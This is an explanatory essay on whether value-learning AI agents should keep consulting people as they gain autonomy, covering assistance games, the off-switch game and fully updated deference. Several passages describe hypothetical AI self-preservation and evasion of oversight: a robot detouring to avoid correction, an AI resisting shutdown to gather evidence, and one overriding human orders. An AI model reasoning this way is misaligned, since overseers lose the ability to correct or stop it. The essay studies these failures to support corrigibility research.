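# Should a value-learning AI keep consulting people about their preferences as it becomes more autonomous?

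## What the argument says and the ideas it uses

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence in which a system uses evidence to work out what people want, instead of receiving a fixed goal from its designers. The *Value Learning* entry on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). The entry describes an agent that considers many possible sets of values and weighs each by how likely it is. The system can gather evidence by watching people or by asking them, and researchers disagree about whether it should ever stop asking.

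Suppose an AI agent has managed Ruth's affairs for a year. It pays her bills, keeps her calendar and answers her routine mail, and she now rarely changes anything it does. A cousin who hasn't written to her during that year invites her to a wedding on the same weekend as a conference where she is due to speak. Ruth has kept every work engagement that year and turned down most parties, so the agent predicts that she would choose the conference. It could send a warm refusal tonight, though it has never asked her anything about her family.

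### Observing and consulting

To act for Ruth, the agent needs a way to compare outcomes. The usual one is a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is for her. Machine-learning researchers call it a reward function. Giving the talk and disappointing the cousin would get one number, the reverse would get another, and the agent would take whichever action it expected to score higher. Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) describes the most far-reaching version of the idea, in which the AI infers from human behaviour an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, and then maximises it. This goes beyond imitation, because an agent that only copied Ruth's habits could never plan her year better than she does.

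Observing means inferring preferences from what people do anyway. The main technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped develop it, describes in *Human Compatible* (2019) a robot watching a traveller accept a window seat without looking at the seat map. If she noticed it was a window seat and was not in a hurry, she probably has no strong preference for an aisle seat. But behaviour often fits several explanations. Quanta Magazine described a two-armed robot at the University of Texas at Austin that watched someone put a fork to the left of a plate and could not tell whether forks belong to the left of plates or on that particular spot on the table. A few more examples settled the matter, but Ruth's agent will not see any more demonstrations before the cousin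 expects a reply.

Consulting means asking a person for a judgement before or during an action. It can cover cases that past behaviour never did, but people's answers can be incomplete. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told the magazine that people asked what they want from a self-driving car will say collision avoidance, though they have many other preferences. Very safe cars, for example, brake so often that their passengers feel sick. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes a dilemma. An assistant that serves the wants people express will reinforce momentary impulses that they would later reject, while one that tries to infer their "true" values may impose an arbitrary interpretation on them.

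Russell prefers a setting called an assistance game, which combines watching people with asking them. In this game, a person and an AI share one goal, which only the person knows at the start. Because the person knows that the machine is learning, she can teach it. In Russell's example, a surgeon with a robot student explains what she is doing and points out mistakes to avoid, which she would never bother to do if she were operating alone. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell writes that the main difference from older AI is that information about preferences flows from people to machines at "run-time", while the machine is working, as well as before it starts.

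How much an AI should consult people about their preferences, and for how long, depends partly on its autonomy. Autonomy here means how much an agent does, and how much is at stake, between one human judgement and the next. An agent that books one dinner and then checks with Ruth has little autonomy, while one that runs her correspondence for a month without checking has a good deal, even if each letter is trivial.

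### The argument in premises

The case for continued asking runs as follows.

1. People are the best source on their own values.
2. An agent's forecast of how a person will react to an outcome can be wrong, sometimes in ways the agent cannot detect.
3. As autonomy grows, an uncorrected error does more damage.
4. Therefore a value-learning agent should keep asking people for judgements as it becomes more autonomous.

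The first premise is about where evidence of people's values lies, and it can hold even if people answer questions badly. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) defines human values as roughly whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". On that definition, a hurried reply from Ruth is evidence of her values but doesn't settle what they are. She would still have access to information the agent lacks, such as her memories, her hopes for the family and how she felt when the envelope arrived.

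Forecasts can go wrong because the agent has too little data, which more data would fix. Misspecification, an error in the agent's built-in assumptions about people, is more worrying. Suppose the agent's model of Ruth sorts every event into work or leisure, and counts weddings as leisure. Another year of records will make the agent more confident about how she trades work against leisure, but its model will still be unable to represent her obligations to a cousin.

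The third premise is easy to grant. Schmidt Sciences' *Humility by Design*, a funder's account of research on AI that asks clarifying questions, points out that agents have begun to handle calendars, inboxes and finances, and that one wrong assumption could lead an agent to pay a fraudulent invoice or send out sensitive information before the user notices. But growing damage does not by itself favour questions over other precautions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) sets out two ways to limit the harm from a wrong reward function. Designers can limit the agent's capabilities, which also makes it less useful, or the agent can keep updating its reward function, either by querying the designer about uncertain outcomes or by learning from its surroundings. Of these methods, only querying the designer involves consulting anyone. The conclusion therefore depends on a further,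 unstated premise, which is the subject of much of the dispute, that asking catches errors the other methods miss and takes no more effort than people will accept.

On the rival view, an agent must learn from people but need not keep asking them. If it can already predict Ruth's answer, asking her gains it nothing and wastes her time. Russell accepts this point within his own model. He writes that if the robot were already certain of its user's preferences, there would be "absolutely nothing to be gained" from consulting her, and that if her time is valuable, the robot should bother her less as it becomes surer. Irving and Askell, who favour learning values through questions, also concede that asking people is slow and expensive.

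There is also clear demand for the kind of assistant the rival view favors. In a newsletter review of Russell's book, Shah wrote that he would be willing to pay a lot of money for an assistant that accurately learned his preferences for meeting times and then scheduled the meetings "completely autonomously". Presumably Ruth wanted an agent for much the same reason. Neither side objects to questions in the first weeks, but they disagree about whether the AI should keep asking after a long run of correct guesses.

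### Who has made the argument

Russell's version rests on three principles for the design of machines. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. Russell uses "preferences" broadly, to cover everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. If you watched two films, each showing in full detail a life you might lead from now on, your choice between those lives would express a preference in this sense. A year of managing someone's bills and meetings would therefore reveal only a small part of their preferences.

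The argument depends mostly on the principle of uncertainty. Russell writes that a machine that takes its objective as known "will never ask whether some course of action is OK", because it already rates that course as the best one. A machine that is uncertain about its objective has a reason for deference, which means letting a person's judgement settle what it does. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates the principles using a robot that can decide at once, hand the decision to the human, or do nothing.

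Russell clearly expects machines of this kind to ask people about their preferences, but the three principles alone do not commit them to asking forever. The machine is "initially" uncertain, which allows for the uncertainty to run out. The word "behavior" also covers far more than answers to questions, so a machine could follow all three principles while mostly watching.

Bridgers, Jain, Greig and Shah of Google DeepMind made the argument more directly in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a December 2024 post on how people and AI systems can jointly supervise other AI systems. They argued that even if AI became better than people at most checking, people would probably still have to confirm that AI systems act in accordance with human values, because those values continue to change. On this subject, they wrote, "humans are definitionally more accurate than non-humans (including AI)". They allowed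 that AI might get quite good at predicting acceptable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, but thought it unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations "without humans being consulted and kept in the loop". The full paper of the same title, by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), repeats the passage with "human preferences" in place of "human values".

The claim is easy to misread. Bridgers later explained, on the authors' behalf, that people can be quite inaccurate about their own values when they are short of time or poorly placed to judge. They meant that nothing counts as a human value unless humans hold it, and that an action no human would endorse even under the best conditions is not aligned with human values. They suggested it would be better to say that humans are "definitionally the source of information about human values". This claim is weaker and easier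 to defend, because it makes human judgment the standard but leaves open how best to find out what that judgment would be.

Bridgers also said that the argument concerned training, evaluation and monitoring more than real-time decisions by deployed systems. The decision about the letter to Ruth's cousin is a real-time one, so anyone who cites the DeepMind passage in favour of asking Ruth tonight needs a further argument.

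The experiment in the 2025 paper supports a more modest claim, that consulting people selectively can help even when the AI is the better judge on average. Jain and colleagues had an AI system and human raters judge whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were factually accurate. The AI was right 87.7 percent of the time, and individual people 75.1 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence, people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Handing those sentences to people raised the overall score to 89.3 percent. This worked because the AI's confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well. However, the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they scored, which may make the result look better than it is. The task was also factual, so the experiment does not test the claim about values, which depends on the argument alone.

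### Reasons for asking

People who agree that Ruth's agent should ask may have quite different reasons, and the reasons do not respond to the same evidence.

One reason for the agent to consult people is to learn what it doesn't know. Ruth may know, for example, that she and this cousin shared a bedroom for six years as children. How useful it is to ask her for this purpose depends on how much she knows that the agent can't predict without her, which shrinks as the agent improves.

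Others worry about safety, because the agent may be wrong in ways it cannot detect. An agent with a badly built model of Ruth can be entirely confident in its refusal letter, so a rule of asking only when unsure would not help her. Jain and colleagues add that more capable AI systems might scheme and sabotage the process meant to check them. They conclude that people should not fully trust such systems' output without better ways to monitor them. A good record of predictions partly answers the worry about safety, provided someone other than the agent kept the record and the new case resembles the old ones.

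A third group thinks the agent should ask Ruth because the decision is hers. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, make this argument about a society choosing its research priorities. They argue that even if an AI could predict an election with certainty, its prediction could not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They distinguish this claim to self-determination from the usefulness of human checks, and say it would remain just as strong if researchers solved alignment and could verify that they had, even though checks would then be less necessary.

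The analogy between Ruth and an electorate holds only in part, because she is one person and her reply to a wedding invitation needs no public deliberation. But if the AI correctly guesses her answer and sends it in her name, she still has not made the decision. A right to decide does not require the AI to ask every time. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can delegate many routine choices, so long as they set the standards and keep real authority to reject what the AI proposes.

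### What an agent can ask for

"Asking" also covers several different things. Russell mentions roughly four when he predicts that machines built on his principles will ask questions, ask for permission, do trial runs to see whether people like a proposal, and accept correction. Here is what each would look like in Ruth's case.

| Request | What happens | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A preference | The agent asks whether she would rather be at the wedding or the conference | She answers about weddings in general and forgets who is getting married |
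| Approval of a plan | The agent shows her the draft refusal and waits | She approves it without reading |
| A rating of a result | The agent sends the refusal and later asks how good a decision it was | The answer comes too late for this wedding |
| A correction | Ruth finds the letter and tells the agent to write again | She has to notice it first |

Each form of consultation serves some of the reasons for consulting better than others. A rating can teach the agent a lot, but it doesn't protect Ruth's right to decide, because the letter has already been sent. Asking for approval protects that right and guards against a mistake tonight, but a simple yes tells the agent little about her reasons. The DeepMind experiment collected ratings. In Russell's best-known example, a robot explains its plan to book an expensive hotel and then waits for approval.

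A user can also approve many actions at once. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes that agents leave authority over agreements, commitments and priorities with their user. They could do extensive work within a mandate the user has approved, without step-by-step intervention, and would refer any commitment beyond it back to the user. That would spare Ruth most of the questions. The agent would still have to judge where its mandate ends. For example, it is unclear whether "answer my routine mail" covers a cousin's wedding invitation.

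## Decision theory on why an uncertain agent gains by asking

An agent that cannot tell whether mail about a cousin's wedding counts as routine could ask Ruth. Whether its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask depends on how it uses that uncertainty when it plans, and the most obvious design gives it a reason to avoid her.

### The delivery robot

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes that design in "IRL and VOI", an undated article on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI. IRL is inverse reinforcement learning, and VOI is value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before acting. The agent in this design finds the reward function that best explains what it has seen of the user, takes the action that function scores highest, and repeats this as new evidence comes in.

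Christiano imagines a robot of this kind delivering an item from a shop. From past observations, it estimates a 60 percent chance that the user wants the item at home and a 40 percent chance that she wants it at her office. Delivering to the right place is worth 1 and to the wrong place 0. Home is the better guess, so the robot heads there. One route passes the restaurant where the user is eating lunch, and if she sees the robot going to the wrong place, she will tell it.

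The robot's current reward function gives 1 for a delivery to the house and 0 for a delivery to the office. If the robot avoids the restaurant where the user is sitting, it will certainly deliver to the house and score 1. If it passes the restaurant, there is a 40 percent chance that she will redirect it to the office, so its expected score is 0.6. The robot will therefore accept a detour that lowers its score by up to 0.4 to stay out of her sight. But the user is better off if it passes her table, because the delivery then always goes to the right place, compared with 60 percent of the time if the robot avoids her.

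Averaging the two guesses does not solve the problem. Suppose the robot scores a home delivery at 0.6 and an office delivery at 0.4, in line with its beliefs. Avoiding her then gets a score of 0.6, while passing her gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, which is still worse. The scores reflect the robot's uncertainty, but the robot is using its current beliefs to judge a future in which it will know more.

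Christiano also considers some cruder changes. If the robot ignores what the user says, it will keep going to the house even if she protests, and it will still take the detour if she might turn it off. If it doesn't foresee that its reward function may change, it has no reason to hide, but in other situations it can go in circles forever, and it still never looks for information.

Rohin Shah finds the same fault in a system that keeps re-estimating a person's reward function from fresh data and always acts on the latest estimate. A plan to disable the learning component scores very well under the current estimate, because it would stop that estimate from changing. Shah still sees value in feedback. He suggests that an AI without it would be like a self-driving car sent from San Francisco to Los Angeles with no sensors, which would need a perfect forecast of the weather, the friction of the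 road and the movements of every other car.

### Two ways to repair it

Christiano offers two repairs and thinks an agent needs at least one of them. One is to have the robot learn the user's preferences about the process as well as the outcome. If asked whether the robot should dodge her so that she couldn't correct it, the user would obviously say no, and the robot can learn this in much the same way it learns where she wants her parcels. Christiano points out that these preferences serve as robust instructions but are not quite human values, since the user has no basic interest in how the robot works. An agent that imitates its user, or does what she would approve of, follows this approach. It may still seek out information, because its user will have opinions about when it should.

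The other repair is to give the robot the permanent goal of promoting whatever this user values, and to treat her values as an unknown fact. When she speaks up, the robot updates its beliefs about her values, as it might update its beliefs about the traffic, but its goal stays the same. To build this, a designer needs a joint probability distribution, which gives the probability of each possible series of observations occurring together with each possible utility function. Following Dewey's original proposal, Christiano would have the robot score a plan by its expected utility given everything the robot will have observed, including observations it has yet to make. If the designer leaves out the future observations, the robot goes back to taking detours. If the designer includes them, avoiding the user scores 0.6, while the route past the restaurant scores 1 because the office really is the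 right place whenever she redirects the robot.

Christiano finds the fixed goal more intuitively attractive, and relatively easy to implement in simple settings. In realistic settings, no agent could compute the full distribution, and the designer has to decide how to combine competing accounts of what is valuable. Learning preferences about process is more ad hoc, but it works better with limited memory and approximate reasoning.

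The choice between them also affects how long an agent keeps asking. An agent with a fixed, unknown goal asks because the answer might change what it does, and this reason weakens as it learns. If an agent has instead learned people's preferences about how decisions are made, it asks because they want to be consulted, which could remain true even when it can guess the answer. Such an agent will also learn not to ask people who want to be left alone.

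### The off-switch game

The best-known formal treatment takes the fixed-goal approach. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot with a plan that is worth some amount U to a human. U can be positive or negative. The human can tell which it is, while the robot has only a probability distribution over the possible values. The robot moves first and has three options:

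- act at once, bypassing the human;
- tell her what it proposes to do and wait, so that she can either allow the plan or switch the robot off;
- switch itself off, which counts as 0.

The payoffs are the same for both players, because the robot's aim is to do well by the human.

| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human does not press it |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Proposes and waits | 0 | U |
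| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Ruth's agent can act at once and send the refusal tonight, wait and show her the draft, or do nothing and leave the cousin without a reply.

The robot's incentive to wait, written Δ, is the difference between what it expects from waiting and the best it can expect without her:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

E is the expected value, an average weighted by the robot's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the human lets the plan go ahead when it is worth U to her. The left-hand term is therefore the expected value of letting her decide. The term subtracted from it is the expected value if the robot decides alone. It would act if E[U] were positive, and otherwise switch itself off for a value of 0.

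Suppose the human is rational, meaning that she allows every plan with a U of zero or more and stops every plan with a negative U. The left-hand term becomes the average of U with each negative value replaced by zero. That replacement cannot lower the average, and an average of numbers that are all zero or more cannot be negative. So waiting is at least as good as acting or switching off, and Δ is never below zero. This is the first part of the paper's Theorem 1. The rest of the theorem is that Δ is strictly positive, and waiting is the single best move, if the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad, even when it is very confident that the plan is good.

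With a rational human, Δ also reduces to the smaller of the gain the robot expects from the cases where the plan is good and the loss the human would prevent in the cases where it is bad. Each is the probability of those cases multiplied by the average gain or loss in them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the reasoning as exactly analogous to the standard theorem in decision theory that the expected value of information is never negative. If getting information takes no time or other resources, a decision-maker can always ignore it and do what she would have done anyway, so having it cannot make her expect to do worse. Here the information is the human's choice, from which the robot learns whether U is positive or negative.

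Her choice carries information only because it depends on U. If the robot modelled her as allowing plans at random, regardless of their worth, waiting for her decision would never be better than choosing the better of acting and switching itself off. Earlier work by Nate Soares and others had tried to make a robot accept shutdown by adjusting its utility function, but at best this left the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In the off-switch game, the robot does better by leaving the human able to stop it.

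The game gives the robot a probability distribution over U without explaining where it came from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds an earlier stage in which the human communicates her preferences and the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate her utilities. The robot then chooses among the same three moves. If the human is fully rational, it still never disables the switch.

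Theorem 1 is a strong result, but it assumes that the human always answers correctly, that answering takes her no time or effort, and that the robot is still uncertain. None of these assumptions is safe in practice. The theorem also covers only one kind of consulting, asking for approval of a single plan.

### What a question is worth

Suppose that sending the refusal is worth 10 to Ruth if her agent has read her correctly and −40 if it has not, and that the agent is 90 percent sure it has. If it sends the letter without asking, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. If it asks and Ruth answers rationally, she will approve the letter in the good case and stop it in the bad one, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Asking therefore adds 4 to the expected value. The simpler form of Δ gives the same figure, because it is the smaller of the expected gain (9) and the expected loss she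 would prevent (4).

A year later the agent has learned more and is 99 percent sure. Sending the letter without asking yields 9.5 and asking first yields 9.9, so asking adds only 0.4.

Ruth then gives the agent more autonomy by no longer checking her sent mail. A mistaken refusal will now go unnoticed until the wedding is over and the family has fallen out, so the bad outcome is valued at −400. The agent is still 99 percent sure, but sending the letter now has an expected value of only 5.9, and asking first is worth 4 again.

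| Agent's confidence | Value if wrong | Best without asking | With asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −40 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 99% | −40 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 0.4 |
| 99% | −400 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 4 |
| 99% | −4,000 | 0 (does nothing) | 9.9 | 9.9 |

If an agent would act without asking, the value of asking is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the size of the loss. Learning reduces the probability, but higher stakes increase the loss. An agent that becomes ten times less likely to err while the loss from an error grows tenfold has as much reason to ask as before. This makes the argument's third premise, about growing damage, more precise. Greater autonomy calls for more asking if the stakes rise faster than the error rate falls and less if they rise more slowly, and the mathematics doesn't determine which will happen.

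In the last row, the possible loss is so large that acting alone would yield −30.1 on average. A sensible agent would not send the letter without Ruth's approval, even though it is 99 percent sure that she would want it sent. At very high stakes, asking can therefore allow an autonomous agent to carry out a good plan that it would otherwise drop, although people often describe consultation as a restriction on such agents.

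Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern when the robot's beliefs about U form a bell curve instead of two possible values. The incentive to wait, Δ, grows as the curve gets wider and shrinks quickly as its average moves away from zero in either direction. With a rational human, Δ is about 0.4 standard deviations when the average is zero, about 0.08 when the average is one standard deviation above zero, and below 0.01 when it is two above. An agent that has good reason to think its plan will help gains very little from checking, unless a mistake could be much worse than the bell curve implies.

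Making an agent less certain than its evidence warrants can strengthen its incentive to wait and consult people, but it can also make the agent less useful. The researchers tested this in a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy signal of what its customer wants. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from extra uncertainty was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. This is a problem for the case for asking, because a more autonomous agent usually has more options.

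These figures are for a single decision, but an answer can be worth much more if the agent can reuse it. If ten invitations depended on the same fact about how Ruth feels about her cousins, and nothing else would reveal it, one question would be worth 40 at the original stakes. An agent that considers only tonight's letter will undervalue the question.

### Assistance games

Assistance games, the setting Russell prefers, extend this reasoning to a series of decisions. The off-switch game is an assistance game with one round. In the general case, the human and the assistant both act in each of a sequence of states. They share a reward that depends on θ (theta), which represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the assistant has only a probability distribution over it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales the method up to far larger problems and reports that earlier studies had mostly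 used small grid worlds with about ten or fewer possible values of θ.

In a 2020 paper, Shah and colleagues described what this model adds to the more usual approach of learning a reward function first and acting on it afterwards. As Shah explained in 2022 on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, the usual approach uses two modules. One works out what the human wants, perhaps by asking her questions, and the other acts on that conclusion. An assistance agent does both jobs in one module, so asking a question is one of the actions it can plan.

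In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and a guess would probably be wrong. But the crust is the same for all three. An assistance agent can plan to make the crust, ask Alice which filling she wants when she comes home, and then add it. A two-module system cannot form that plan because the module that bakes is separate from the one that can ask questions.

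An agent that plans for an answer acts differently before it asks. The robot makes the crust first because doing so doesn't commit it to anything. For the same reason, Ruth's agent might write to the cousin tonight to say that Ruth will reply by Friday, which keeps both the wedding and the conference possible.

Shah also argues that an assistance agent asks better questions. A household robot that set out to learn its owner's whole reward function might ask when she likes to eat dinner, then what colour she would paint her house, and eventually where she would want to hide if Martians landed, because the answers are all part of that function. An assistance agent predicts which situations it is likely to face, and would not ask about Martians until there was some sign of them. This partly answers the complaint that a value-learning agent would never stop pestering people, since in this model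 it has no reason to ask about anything that will not affect its plans.

The agent can also learn from behaviour while it is helping. In another of Shah's examples, a robot loading the dishwasher notices someone collecting ingredients for a pie, so it fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A system that learned first and acted later would have to watch her bake the whole pie and help next time. The example also gives some support to the view that agents should ask less, because the robot helps without asking anything.

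Shah notes that an assistance agent that must do all its communicating in one phase and all its acting in another is equivalent to a system that learns the reward first. Such a system is therefore a special case of an assistance agent, and an ideal assistance agent can never do worse than it, since it could always choose to ask everything at the start. Theorem 1 has much the same logic. But Shah is comparing how systems behave once they are running, not how developers train them, and says that training on human feedback could produce either kind.

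Some experimental evidence supports combining learning with action. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) describe an assistant that suggests an action at each step and infers the person's goals and biases from whether she accepts it. They tested it on simulated people who were planning a day trip or managing a stock of products. It earned them significantly more reward than assistants that first learned a reward function and then took over. The researchers note that when goals are uncertain, an assistant that takes over has to be more cautious, because nobody is there to reject its bad ideas. A hybrid that could also act for itself did better than advice alone, but with weaker safety guarantees. The simulated people also made choices according to a formula that the researchers had specified, and real people's goals and biases may be harder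 to infer.

Most of the theory rests on assumptions that Ruth would not meet. *A sketch of helpfulness theory with equivocal principals*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, lists several for the standard model: the person's reward function never changes, the agent cannot influence it, both of them see the state of the world perfectly, both receive accurate reward signals, and the person knows for certain what she wants. The post focuses on the last assumption and distinguishes people who could find out what they want with enough time and effort from people who never fully will. The first group could work out their preferences before teaching the agent, which reduces the problem to one that researchers know how to solve. The second group is much harder to help.

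Theorists have begun to relax the assumption that preferences stay fixed. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game that a human and an assistant play over many rounds, with preferences that can change between rounds. They measure how far the pair falls short of the best joint strategy in hindsight, and give the first efficient learning algorithms with proven guarantees for this kind of repeated game. They also prove limits on how well an assistant can learn in some versions of the game.

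The assistant in that game never asks a question, but it observes the reward after each round, a number for how well things turned out for the human. The game therefore doesn't show that an agent can learn enough by only watching what people do. Ruth's agent has no such number for the letter to her cousin, so it would have to infer one from her later behaviour or ask her.

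## Decision theory on when the reason to ask runs out

In the calculations so far, Ruth always judged her agent's draft correctly. But she might read it on a crowded train, mix up two conferences and stop a refusal she would have wanted to send. Once the agent allows for such mistakes, it can calculate a lower expected value for letting her decide than for acting without her. If it maximises expected value, it will then act without her.

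### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove, as a corollary to Theorem 1, that when a robot is certain what its plan is worth, waiting for the human is optimal only if she is rational. Such a robot has nothing to learn from her, so her decision can at best match its own. They add that a robot that knows exactly what a person wants may still lack some fact about the world that she has, and so choose a course she knows to be disastrous.

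Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and a small child could not recognise a fault in its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

Most people fall between the toddler and the perfect judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model them as "noisily rational", meaning they often choose wrongly when little is at stake but rarely when a lot is. Such a person allows a plan worth U to her with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). At β = 0 she never errs, and as β grows her choices approach a coin toss. If Ruth's β is 10, she would stop a letter worth 10 to her about 27 percent of the time, but approve one worth −40 less than 2 percent of the time.

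When the robot's beliefs about U form a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here C is the event that the human overrides what the robot would have done alone. The second term is the robot's expected loss if she overrode it at random. In the first term, π′(U) measures how quickly her chance of allowing the plan rises as the plan gets better. The robot therefore waits only if it has enough doubt, and her choices depend enough on how good the plan is, to outweigh the expected loss from random overrides.

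Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both the bell curve and the formula for mistakes. They show that five numbers settle the matter: the probability that the plan is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it is not, and the probability that the person judges correctly in each of those two cases. (The theorem as printed has the wrong probability in its last term, but the proof has the right one.)

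Ruth's letter was worth 10 if the agent had read her correctly and −40 if it had not, and the agent was 90 percent sure it had. Suppose she judges the letter wrongly with probability e, whether or not the agent has read her correctly. Letting her decide is then worth 0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 40 × e, or 9 − 13e. Sending the letter without asking is worth 5, so letting her decide is better only if e is below about 0.31.

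| Agent's confidence | Value if wrong | Best without asking | Letting Ruth decide | Deferring pays if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −40 | 5 | 9 − 13e | 0.31 |
| 99% | −40 | 9.5 | 9.9 − 10.3e | 0.04 |
| 99% | −400 | 5.9 | 9.9 − 13.9e | 0.29 |
| 99% | −4,000 | 0 (does nothing) | 9.9 − 49.9e | 0.20 |

After a year of learning, the agent moves from the first row to the second, where deferring to Ruth is worthwhile only if she is right more than 96 percent of the time. Higher stakes then lower that threshold, for the same reason that they raised the value of a question, but only up to a point. In the last row, the agent's alternative is to do nothing, and a mistaken approval would be so harmful that Ruth has to judge fairly well for it to be worth letting her decide.

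The kind of mistake Ruth makes also matters. If she errs only by approving drafts without reading them, letting her decide is worth 9 − 4e in the first row, which never falls below the 5 from acting alone. Asking her may be pointless, but it does no harm. If she errs only by stopping good letters, deferring is worth 9 − 9e, and the agent does better without her once e passes 0.44. At 99 percent confidence, that threshold falls to 0.04. So at moderate stakes, mistaken refusals give a confident agent much more reason to bypass her than careless approvals do. In the last row, careless approvals do the damage instead.

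### Learning from orders that are sometimes wrong

An agent that works for someone over a long period can learn what she wants even if some of her instructions are mistaken. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that receive an order from a person at every step. One always obeys, while the other estimates her preferences from all her orders so far and takes the action that looks best on that estimate, even if it differs from the order.

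"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot that best estimates a person's preferences never does worse on average than one that simply obeys, and that it obeys every order only if the person is rational. In the paper's simulations, where the robot had ten possible actions and the person cared about ten features of each, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed orders only when they were the best available. The more mistakes the person made, the more the robot gained in the end by disobeying, although it also took longer to learn the person's preferences.

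This result formally supports the view that agents should defer less as they learn. The person in the model keeps giving orders, however, while having less and less influence over what the robot does.

The result also depends on whether the robot's model of her is right. When Milli and colleagues removed some of the features she cared about from the model, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than the robot that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than necessary but eventually reached the full benefit. An agent whose model includes only work and leisure is missing features and will overrule Ruth too readily.

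Milli and colleagues suggest a test for this, in which the robot obeys every order during a trial period (ten orders in their simulation). For each order, it checks whether an estimate of the person's preferences based on that order alone would have led it to do what the person asked. If the robot's model has the right features, the estimate nearly always would, so frequent mismatches mean that the model probably lacks something and the robot should go on obeying. In the simulation, this check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were. They advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but should err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

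### Fully updated deference

An agent may lose its reason to defer to a person once it has learned enough, even if that person never errs. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI risk organisation, raised it as an objection to the hope that uncertainty about values will produce corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it.

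Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that considers three utility functions equally likely to be right. No outcome does well on all three. The AI believes that humans, left to themselves, tend to pursue whichever function is right. After it begins to favour the first, it sees its programmers approaching the shutdown button and concludes that the first must be wrong, which leaves the second and third at 50 percent each.

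The AI now has five options. It can keep pursuing the first function, switch to the second, switch to the third, pursue a compromise between the second and third, or shut down and let the humans act on their own. Suppose it would score 100 by pursuing the right function and 0 by pursuing the wrong one. Switching to the second or third is then worth 50 on average. If the best compromise scores 55 and the humans would score 70 on their own, the AI should shut down. The humans are less capable than the AI, but they would do better because they would be pursuing the right function.

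Yudkowsky objects that the AI has a sixth option, which is to avoid being shut down, gather all the evidence it can about which function is right, and then pursue that function. This option is worth close to 100. The humans' only advantage was knowing what to aim at, and the AI can learn that by studying them.

Deference can fail while the AI is still learning and quite uncertain. When the programmers try to press the button, the AI compares the 70 it would get by shutting down now with the 100 it expects to reach later. Arbital makes the point more generally. If we can predict that an AI will want to act without interference once it has seen all the evidence, a sufficiently intelligent AI can predict this too, and will behave as though it had already seen the evidence.

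Making the AI believe that it can never learn which function is right does not help, because the AI would then have no reason to defer to people. It defers to them because their behaviour depends on the right function, and that dependence lets the AI learn about the function from their behaviour.

An AI that takes the sixth option may well ask people many questions. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It asks people what that colour is, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. The question was sincere, and the answer changed what the AI did, but being asked gave people no control. On a smaller scale, Ruth's agent might quiz her about her cousins in January, then manage her family life without her from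 February.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) finds a milder version of the problem when the off-switch game runs for many rounds. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions. The robot proposes the first action, and the human tells it to shut off. The robot learns that the first action is bad, but it has 99 rounds left in which the second might be good, so it does better to skip a turn and propose the second action than to shut off as instructed. The paper fixes this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", so that the robot can infer from an order to shut off that nothing else is worth trying either.

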